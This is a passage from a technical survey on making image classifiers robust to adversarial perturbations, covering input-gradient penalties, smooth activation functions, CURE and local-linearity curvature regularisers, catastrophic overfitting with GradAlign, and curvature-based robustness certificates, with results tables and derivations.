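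On the Swin transformer, an ℓ1 gradient penalty and training on single-step attacks behaved very differently, although they are nearly equivalent in the first-order theory. At one point, the network trained on single-step attacks had 52% accuracy against such attacks but under 10% against PGD. The loss surface had evidently bent so that one full step reached a harmless point, while more damaging points remained within the perturbation budget. The penalty depends only on the slope at the image, so training can't exploit a particular landing point, and the penalised network did not collapse.

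### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success of a simple penalty, where similar ones had disappointed, to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Swin transformers use GELU, which closely resembles ReLU but is smooth, with no corner at zero. SiLU is another smooth activation function.

They tested the idea on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that normally uses ReLU. From a pretrained copy, they made two variants, replacing every ReLU with GELU in one and with SiLU in the other. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned both variants for three epochs (passes through the training data) and did the same with the original. They then trained all three networks for 50 epochs with the penalty and, separately, with adversarial training. They kept the other training settings the same and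 held the networks' normalisation statistics fixed to isolate the effect of the activation. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training | Activation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
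| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU adds 23 points of robust accuracy when the network is trained with the gradient penalty, but only 1 point with adversarial training. GELU therefore does little for robustness by itself, and helps here because it makes the penalty work.

The problem with ReLU shows up in a single unit with output ReLU(wx + b). The derivative with respect to x is w if wx + b is positive and 0 if it is negative, so a squared penalty on it equals either w² or 0. The penalty's derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the corner at wx + b = 0, so gradient descent doesn't account for the fact that a tiny change in b can carry the unit across the corner and switch the whole penalty on or off. When wx + b goes from −0.01 to 0.01, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's moves from 0.492 to 0.508.

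A deep ReLU network has many such corners. Each training step pushes some units across them, which changes the input gradient in ways that the computed derivative does not capture. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it differentiates only the loss at the attacked image, never a gradient, and the loss has no jumps.

The main failure here seems to be in the optimisation, because the table shows clean accuracy collapsing to 16.94% along with robustness. A second possible explanation is that ReLU networks can have a small gradient at an image and a sharp kink right beside it, but that would produce poor robustness with good clean accuracy.

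The penalty can still work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU throughout and reached 41.3% at 8 levels on CIFAR-10. A plausible reason is that their finite difference compares two losses, each of which changes continuously with the weights, so a corner between the two points affects the penalty gradually. Exact double backpropagation uses only the slope on the image's side of the corner. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the papers also differ in datasets and penalty strengths.

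Tuning may matter too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed unless training used an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's steps separately, and started with a very low learning rate. They did not report a search for settings that suit ReLU, so gentler training might well improve on 6.82%.

### Recent follow-ups

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varies how sharply the activation function bends and measures the effect on robustness under adversarial training. Across several architectures and datasets, robustness was best when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This is considerably higher than for GELU (about 0.8) or SiLU (0.5), so smoother activations are not always better. Whether the same range suits a gradient penalty is an open question, since the penalty relies on smoothness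 in a way that adversarial training does not.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) applies the idea to the robustness of attribution methods, which use gradients to show which pixels a prediction depended on. Small changes to the image can distort these explanations as well. The paper describes an explicit Jacobian penalty as too computationally demanding and instead replaces ReLU with a smoother function, which reduces the curvature with respect to the input without adding a term to the loss.

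Gradient penalties seem to do little for ordinary accuracy or for robustness to random corruption. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) compared six options, including no regulariser, in 960 training runs on small networks with images, text, tables and heart recordings. The squared input-gradient penalty averaged 76.36% accuracy, against 76.27% without any regulariser. About half of the datasets were corrupted, for example with wrong labels or random noise, and the penalty made only a small difference on those. First-order theory predicts the weak result on noise, because random changes to many pixels largely cancel. None of the tests used adversarial attacks.

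### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

Despite the remaining 4.5-point gap, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks are almost equally smooth at the unperturbed images. The average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and their average curvature is nearly the same.

The penalised and adversarially trained networks differ a short distance from each image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from each image toward its attacked version and measured the loss along the way. The penalised network's gradient grew faster, and its curvature rose well above the adversarially trained network's. Within the budget of 4 levels, its loss departed from a straight line by about twice as much on average. In Finlay and Oberman's terms, the penalised network matches the adversarially trained one on the size of the gradient but is worse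 on ω.

Evaluating the penalty at points other than the original images improves robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the penalised network with small random noise added to the images, robust accuracy rose from 51.66% to 52.04%. When they started from the adversarially trained network and applied the penalty at attacked images, robust accuracy reached 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone. This second method has to search for attacks again, so it loses the penalty's main advantage.

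Where the input gradient is large matters, as well as how large it is. Large gradients tend to lie along the edges of objects in adversarially trained networks and in flat areas in ordinarily trained ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, without explicitly limiting the gradient's size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 levels, compared with zero for ordinary training.

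Alignment worked only in this form. Aligning the absolute size of the gradient instead allowed a shortcut in training, where the gradient was large at the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel. The resulting maps looked right, but the network was not robust.

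## How does curvature regularisation work, and does it make networks robust?

A gradient penalty makes the loss nearly flat at each training image, but the loss can still bend upward a short distance away. Curvature regularisation reduces this bending by training the network so that the input gradient changes little near each image. The gradient at the image then reliably predicts how the loss changes around it.

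### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Curvature regularisation came from an observation about adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on adversarial examples. They estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image before and after fine-tuning, averaging over 100 test images. In the ordinary network, only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues (one per image coordinate) were large, and fine-tuning made those few much smaller.

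The flattening also shows in how well simple attacks work. These are the accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Replacing the single step with a twenty-step search lowers the original network's accuracy by 38 points and the fine-tuned network's by only 4. The fine-tuned network is much harder to fool, yet one step finds nearly all of its adversarial examples that twenty steps find.

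None of this proves that low curvature causes the robustness. Adversarial training might work in some other way and flatten the loss as a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue for the causal link with a theorem and with a training method that flattens the loss without using any attacked images.

### How curvature limits the safe distance

Take a two-class network and assume that its loss near an image is exactly quadratic, with gradient g and Hessian H. Let c be the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the answer flips. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which we take to be positive, and u its eigenvector. For a slope s, define the distance

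$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}.$$

The smallest change that fools the network, r\*, then satisfies

$$D\big(\|g\|\big) \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; D\big(|g^\top u|\big),$$

with all lengths in the ℓ2 norm.

The lower bound holds because a change of length a can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖a from the slope plus νa²/2 from the curvature. Setting this sum equal to c and solving for a gives the left-hand side. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The slope along u is |gᵀu|, so the same calculation gives the right-hand side.

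With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound falls as follows:

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|
| 0 (the limit) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.20 |

When the curvature ν is large, the safe distance shrinks roughly as √(2c/ν), so a regulariser has to cut the curvature by a factor of four to double that distance.

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u on 1,000 test images. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in the same number of dimensions. At ν = 4 in the example, the true distance is between 0.50 and 0.61 for a cosine of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for a cosine of 0.90.

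The theorem applies to the quadratic approximation, but a real network can curve more sharply farther from the input. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect flatter networks to be more robust, but it does not certify the robustness of any particular network.

### The CURE penalty

The natural quantity to penalise is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is the squared Frobenius norm of H. Computing a full matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 second derivatives for every image would take far too long. But if z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, then

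$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|Hz\|_2^2\big],$$

because z has variance 1 along every eigenvector. The finite difference from the first section turns Hz into a comparison of two gradients, so each random z gives an estimate of the norm without forming H.

Random directions are wasteful, though, because only a few eigenvalues are large and a random direction barely touches them. The gradient lies much closer to the direction of greatest curvature, as the cosine of 0.43 shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use a single direction and penalise

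$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|_2}.$$

The method is called CURE, for curvature regularisation. Taking the sign of the gradient makes z point towards a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, which suits the attacks used in the tests, although using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The penalty's coefficient absorbs the factor 1/h².

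The shifted point x + hz lies in the same direction from the image as a single-step attack. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked point, whereas CURE instead penalises the difference between the gradients at x + hz and at the image. Computing this penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and CURE fine-tunes an ordinary trained network for only 20 epochs.

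The step h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raise it from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and keep it there. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of length 1.5 would move each coordinate by only about 0.03 of a level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same step moves each coordinate by about 7 levels, close to an 8-level budget. The 0-to-1 scale fits their aim better, since they want to measure the gradient over a neighbourhood and not just at a point.

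### What CURE achieved

On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, the results were:

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE's robust accuracy is 7.4 points lower than adversarial training's on the smaller network and 4.4 points lower on the larger one, where its clean accuracy is also lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this comparable to adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% at 12 levels, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

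A network whose gradient barely changes might seem robust only because gradient-based attacks have trouble searching it, a problem called gradient masking. Attacking the WideResNet with SPSA tests for this, because SPSA estimates the best direction from loss values at randomly chosen points and never uses the network's own gradient. If the gradient were masked, we would expect SPSA to reduce accuracy more than PGD does. It reduced accuracy less, to 44.5% compared with 41.1% under 100-step PGD.

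Stronger attacks lowered CURE's accuracy by a few points. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran a separate attack towards each wrong class and counted the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeded. A published CURE network had 37.6% accuracy under this attack, and a published adversarially trained one had 44.5%. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, re-tested most of the recent defences in 2020. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Croce and Hein concluded that standard PGD training was the most robust method unless the network was also trained on extra unlabelled data.

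Part of CURE's deficit came from its training settings. Qin and colleagues retrained the same wide network with CURE and with adversarial training, using a better learning-rate schedule and a smooth activation function. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose to 45.4% for CURE and 48.8% for adversarial training, a gap of 3.4 points.

In that comparison, CURE reaches over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on any attacked images. This is good evidence that flattening the loss accounts for much of what adversarial training does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from effects beyond the second order, or from a poor choice of the step h and the penalty strength.

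### Local linearity regularisation

CURE checks the gradient at one point, in one direction. Qin and colleagues instead search the whole budget for the point where the straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong. Their measure is

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+v)-\ell(x)-g^\top v\,\big| .$$

This is almost the same as Finlay and Oberman's ω from the previous section, but it counts errors in both directions and applies to one image at a time. Adding and subtracting the linear term shows at once that, for any change v within the budget,

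$$|\ell(x+v)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |g^\top v| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

An attacker can gain only what the slope and the departure from a straight line allow, so the method penalises both. The training loss is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|g^\top v^*|,$$

where v\* is the point at which the straight line fails worst. Each training step works as follows:

1. Start from a random change v within the budget.
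2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the error of the straight-line prediction, staying within the budget.
3. Add the error at the resulting point, and the slope term, to the ordinary loss.
4. Update the weights to reduce the total.

Step 2 resembles PGD and takes similar computation per iteration, but the method works with far fewer iterations. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4 levels, Qin and colleagues used two iterations, compared with 30 for adversarial training. This may be because a network can defeat a short attack by making its loss more curved, but this method penalises that curvature.

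Neither CURE nor γ limits the slope. A steep but perfectly straight loss would satisfy both, even though a small change could raise it a lot. Qin and colleagues prove that the usual log loss largely rules this out. If the network gives the correct class a probability p_y, then

$$|g^\top v| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+e\big)},$$

where e is the size of the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and a negligible e, the slope term is at most 0.47. The bound exists because the log loss is itself a curved function of the class scores, so a change that moves the scores usually bends the loss too. In a test with μ = 0, a network trained with two search steps still reached 44.5% under the strongest attack. Keeping the slope term helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

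Qin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, using the same wide network. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean | One attack per image | One attack per wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
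| Local linearity | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

The adversarially trained network does best under the easier attack but loses 5.2 points under the harder one, compared with 1.9 for the local linearity network. When the loss is nearly linear, a stronger attack does little more damage than a weak one, so weak tests overstate the network's robustness by less.

The method did better still on ImageNet. At 4 levels it reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, against 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. These robust accuracies come from 1,000 images and do not include the attack on every wrong class, which would have taken days. At 16 levels, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and the local linearity network had lower clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one, 51.2% against 64.1%.

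### Why one-step adversarial training collapses

Qin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy under the strongest attack the researchers used. Training with four steps raised accuracy to 45.9%, and using sixteen barely improved it further. The linearity error γ was around 10 in the networks with 0.0% accuracy and around 0.1 in the others.

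Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, while training a ResNet-18 on single-step attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 levels. The network became steadily more robust for about 22 epochs. Then, within a single epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

A single gradient step is the best possible attack if the gradient is constant across all perturbations within the budget, and a poor one otherwise. As with the Swin transformer in the previous section, training had made the loss so curved that the step landed on an input that did not fool the network.

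Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending with gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which is 1 for a linear loss. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients had become almost perpendicular.

An earlier remedy was to start the single step from a random point. Wong and colleagues suggested that this gave the network a more varied set of attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training with PGD attacks forced onto the corners of the budget, where single-step attacks also land. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They found that a random start shortens the average attack from 8 levels per coordinate to about 7, and the straight-line prediction is more accurate over shorter distances.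 Cutting the step to 7 levels without a random start gave 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with one. A random start also only delays the collapse to larger budgets, since robust accuracy still fell to 0% at a budget of 10 levels.

Shallow networks can collapse too. One with a single convolutional layer and four filters collapsed at 10 levels. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. A tiny random change to the image switched nearly half of that filter's ReLU units from off to on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

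Their regulariser, GradAlign, adds the following term to single-step adversarial training:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where η is uniform noise within the budget. It resembles CURE but ignores the length of the gradient. Halving both gradients would cut CURE's penalty to a quarter and leave GradAlign's unchanged. This suits its purpose, because the attacked images already push the network to be robust, and GradAlign only has to keep the single step accurate.

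GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32 levels, and brought single-step training close to training with ten-step PGD. It makes single-step training about three times slower, because it needs double backpropagation. Ten-step PGD training takes roughly five and a half times as many passes through the network as single-step training, so single-step training with GradAlign keeps most of its speed advantage.

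GradAlign does not help where training does not collapse. On CIFAR-10, all the methods performed about equally at budgets up to 6 levels, and on ImageNet, plain single-step training did not collapse at the usual budgets of 2 and 4 levels.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) takes a similar approach but penalises the error of the straight-line prediction at the point where the single step lands. It also rescales the step. The penalty resembles the γ of Qin and colleagues but doesn't require the search.

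ELLE, a method from 2024, avoids double backpropagation altogether. It draws two random points within the budget, x_a and x_b, and a third point between them, and penalises

$$\Big(\ell\big((1-t)x_a+t x_b\big)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2 ,$$

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if the loss is straight between the two points. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the quantity inside the large brackets equals −½t(1−t)dᵀHd, with d = x_b − x_a, so the penalty measures curvature using three loss values and no input gradients.

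### Smoother activation functions

Another way to reduce curvature is to change the activation function, which adds no term to the loss. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where σ is a smooth activation function. Its Hessian with respect to the input is

$$W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1 ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For given weights, an activation function with a smaller second derivative σ″ gives a lower limit on the curvature. Training could cancel the effect by choosing larger weights. But Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured the largest eigenvalues in adversarially trained networks and found that they were indeed larger with more sharply curved activation functions.

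They were interested in robust overfitting, which is a slower problem than the collapse above. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. These are their robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels:

| Activation | Largest σ″ | Training images | Test, end of training | Test, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
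| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | jump in slope | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The gap between training and test accuracy shrinks from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because accuracy on the training images is lower. At the best checkpoint, ReLU is still slightly ahead of the smooth functions, so SiLU adds no robustness here if training stops at that point.

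The advantage is clearer at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the ReLU network fell from 25.9% at its best checkpoint to 18.8% at the end, while the SiLU network fell only from 25.8% to 24.3%.

Over the distances relevant to attacks, the total change in an activation function's slope may matter more than how sharply it bends. This could explain ReLU's position in the table. Its second derivative is effectively infinite at the corner, but its slope changes by only 1 in total, from 0 to 1, whereas LiSHT's goes from about −1 to 1. Singla and colleagues use a similar idea for Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. They treat the difference between its two slopes as its approximate curvature, and find that robust overfitting disappears when this difference is small.

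*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* found the best range of 4 to 10 mentioned in the previous section. It tested three families of activation function on CIFAR-10, each with an adjustable sharpness α that was varied from 1 to 50. The simplest is the softplus function, (1/α) log(1 + e^{αx}), a rounded ReLU whose largest second derivative is α/4. The three families had nearly the same robust accuracy at any given largest second derivative below 15, including at the peak.

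Under AutoAttack at 8 levels, the best setting of the three families reached 54.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.7% for GELU, 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for SiLU. Singla and colleagues also found that SiLU had lower robust accuracy than ReLU at the best checkpoint. Both papers' results suggest that the least curved activation functions are too close to linear for the best robust accuracy.

Each setting had only one training run. The broad peak is believable because neighbouring settings agree, and so do the families. Its exact edges and the 3.1-point lead over GELU are less certain, especially the lead, which comes from the best of many runs.

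The range from 4 to 10 is also unlikely to be best for every network. For all three families, the function with sharpness α satisfies σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx)/α, so changing the sharpness from 1 to α in a plain network has the same effect as multiplying the weights before a unit by α and dividing the weights after it by α. The choice of α can therefore matter only through training, for instance through the size of the initial weights or a penalty on large weights. A network whose signals had a different typical size would probably have a different best range.

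The paper attributes the peak to a loss that is flatter with respect to the weights. It finds that the diagonal of the weight-space Hessian is smallest in the same range, from 4 to 10. But it measured this in networks trained without attacks, so the result may not hold for the robust networks. The measurements also concern the weights, so they do not show whether curvature with respect to the image is lowest in that range too.

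### Certificates from curvature

The bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues becomes a real guarantee if we replace the curvature at one point with a proven limit on the curvature everywhere. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compute such a limit. Let m be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds another class's, G the norm of that difference's gradient at the image, and C a Lipschitz constant for the gradient. A change v lowers the lead by at most G‖v‖ + C‖v‖²/2, so the other class cannot overtake as long as

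$$\|v\| < \frac{-G+\sqrt{G^2+2Cm}}{C}.$$

The certified radius is the smallest such value over all the other classes. With G = 1, m = 1 and C = 4, the formula gives 0.5. It is the same formula as the earlier lower bound, with a margin in place of the loss gap and C in place of ν.

An ordinary Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of m/L, where L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere. If L is 2 in this example, that radius is also 0.5, and the curvature certificate gives a larger radius whenever C is below 4. The curvature certificate benefits from using the actual slope at the image, which may be much smaller than L.

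The hard part is finding a small enough C for a deep network. When a function f follows a function g, the curvature bound for the combination is

$$C_{f\circ g} \le L_f\,C_g + C_f\,L_g^2 ,$$

where each L is a Lipschitz constant. Applying this rule layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network, but it can grow very fast. Ten layers that each have L = 2 and C = 1 give a bound of 523,776. If every layer has L = 1 instead, the curvature bounds simply add up, to 10. Entesari and colleagues therefore recommend building the network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also tighten the bound by fixing one of the two points in the definition at the image under test. For the function tanh, whose overall Lipschitz constant is 1, the constant measured from x = 2 is below 0.582.

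The method needs an activation function with a continuous derivative, so it excludes ReLU. During training, the bound goes into the loss as a penalty. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies at three ℓ2 radii were:

| Network and training | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Lipschitz-based method | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
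| Layers with L = 1, no curvature penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Layers with L = 1, curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty improves certified accuracy in both comparisons, especially at larger radii. In the second, it also lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. These networks are small, and their results are far below the 81.7% at radius 0.14 that LipNeXt reached with a much larger network and extra training images. Nobody has yet shown that curvature certificates work at that scale.

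The same inequality can also prove that an attack exists. If the other class's lead must rise by more than the margin within the budget, however much the gradient changes along the way, the image is vulnerable. In a network with 56.2% clean accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of the test images as safe at radius 0.14 and proved 6.45% vulnerable, so its robust accuracy is between 47.2% and 49.7%. An ordinary PGD attack lowers the upper limit to 48.5%, because each successful attack also proves an image vulnerable. The attack certificates are therefore useful mainly for saving the time it takes to run PGD.

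Srinivas and colleagues (2022) likewise design the network for low curvature, but aim for measured robustness instead of a certificate. According to Entesari and colleagues, the design combines a shifted softplus activation function with limits on the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, and without limits they could amplify the signals enough to undo the effect of a gently curved activation function.

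### Stable explanations

Low curvature also stabilises gradient-based explanations, which change whenever the gradient changes direction, even if the prediction stays the same.

The May 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* mainly proposes raising the learning rate rather than adding a penalty term. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply with respect to the weights, because each step would overshoot, so it finds flatter solutions. The paper argues that, under certain assumptions, these solutions also have lower curvature with respect to the input.

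To measure stability, the paper searches for the small change to an image that rotates the explanation most while keeping the output similar. The score is 0 if the explanation does not move and cannot exceed about 2. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the results for a ResNet-50 were:

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
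| Jacobian penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | 75% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

A score of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of roughly 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The larger learning rate does as well as the Jacobian penalty, which makes training about four times slower. The paper labels that penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but it acts on first derivatives. Sensitivity fell less for a vision transformer, from 0.11 to 0.07.

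The larger learning rate often fails to stabilise explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly the network combines different parts of the image. The paper attributes this to the softmax that makes those weights add up to 1. A larger learning rate lets the attention concentrate on fewer parts of the image, and a small change to the image can then shift it further. The tests used small datasets and networks trained from scratch. They measured the stability of explanations, so they do not show that a larger learning rate would protect predictions from attack.

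## How are the three methods related mathematically?

Averaging over noise, penalising the gradient and penalising curvature all act on terms of the same Taylor expansion. If g is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the input x, and H is the Hessian, then a small change v to the input changes the loss from ℓ(x) to roughly ℓ(x) + gᵀv + ½vᵀHv. The gradient penalty limits the first-order term, gᵀv, and the curvature penalty limits the second-order term, ½vᵀHv. Averaging over noise also acts on the second-order term, but in a different way.

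### What noise adds to the loss

Replace v with Gaussian noise η of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and take the average. The slope term gᵀη averages to zero, because η and −η are equally likely. In the curvature term, the product of two different coordinates of η also averages to zero, while the square of one coordinate averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H is left:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(x+\eta)\big] \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

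The trace tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Third-order terms cancel for the same reason as first-order ones, so for a smooth loss the error is of order σ⁴.

A two-dimensional example compares this with the penalties. Let the loss be exactly quadratic, with g = (1, 0) and H = diag(4, 0), and let σ = 0.5 and the ℓ2 attack budget ε = 0.5. Noise adds 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 to the loss, and the gradient penalty ε‖g‖₂ also adds 0.5. The attacker's best move is 0.5 along the first coordinate, which adds 1.0, half from the slope and half from the curvature.

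The noise term and the gradient penalty are equal here only by coincidence, and each accounts for a different half of the worst case.

If H is instead diag(4, −4), the upward bend in one coordinate and the downward bend in the other cancel in the trace, so noise adds nothing. The gradient penalty is still 0.5, and the attacker can still gain 1.0 by leaving the second coordinate unchanged. The table gives these two cases and four others. One of its curvature columns gives the squared length of Hz, where z is the unit vector along the gradient, and the other gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Both would need a coefficient before being added to the training loss.

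| g | H | Noise | Gradient penalty | ‖Hz‖² along g | Sum of λ² | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | diag(4, −4) | 0 | 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 1.0 |
| (3, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | diag(40, 0) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 5.5 |
| (0, 1) | diag(4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0) | diag(−4, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 0.13 |

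The noise term does not depend on the slope, and positive and negative curvatures can cancel out in it. When the curvature rises tenfold, the worst case rises to 5.5, but the gradient penalty stays at 0.5.

Curvature penalties also ignore the slope, as the third row shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues square the eigenvalues so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, but this penalises a downward bend as much as an upward one, even though with a downward bend the attacker gains only 0.13. Their practical version measures curvature only along the gradient (or its sign), so it can miss curvature in other directions, as in the fifth row.

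In high dimensions, the noise must also be much longer than the attack to have a comparable effect. Suppose the Hessian of the loss at a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 4 and 3,071 eigenvalues of zero. Noise with the same typical length as the attack, 0.5, has σ of about 0.009 and adds only 0.00016 to the loss. To match the attack's loss increase of 0.5, the noise needs σ = 0.5 in every coordinate, which gives it a length of about 28.

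### Bishop's result

The trace becomes more useful once we know how the loss depends on the network's outputs. For the squared error ½‖f(x) − y‖², differentiating twice gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \|J\|_F^2 + \sum_k \big(f_k(x)-y_k\big)\,\Delta f_k(x),$$

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and Δf_k is the sum of the second derivatives of output k with respect to each input coordinate. If the network fits the data closely, the errors f_k(x) − y_k are small and the second part nearly vanishes. Noise then adds about (σ²/2)‖J‖²_F, a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm. The cancellation in the second row of the table can't occur in this case, because H is close to JᵀJ, which has no negative eigenvalues.

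Bishop showed that the individual errors do not have to be small. The same input may come with different labels, and the function that minimises squared error returns their average. The errors around that average cancel, so at the minimum the second part contributes nothing at order σ². (Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of one half in front of the second derivatives, which makes no difference because the term drops out.)

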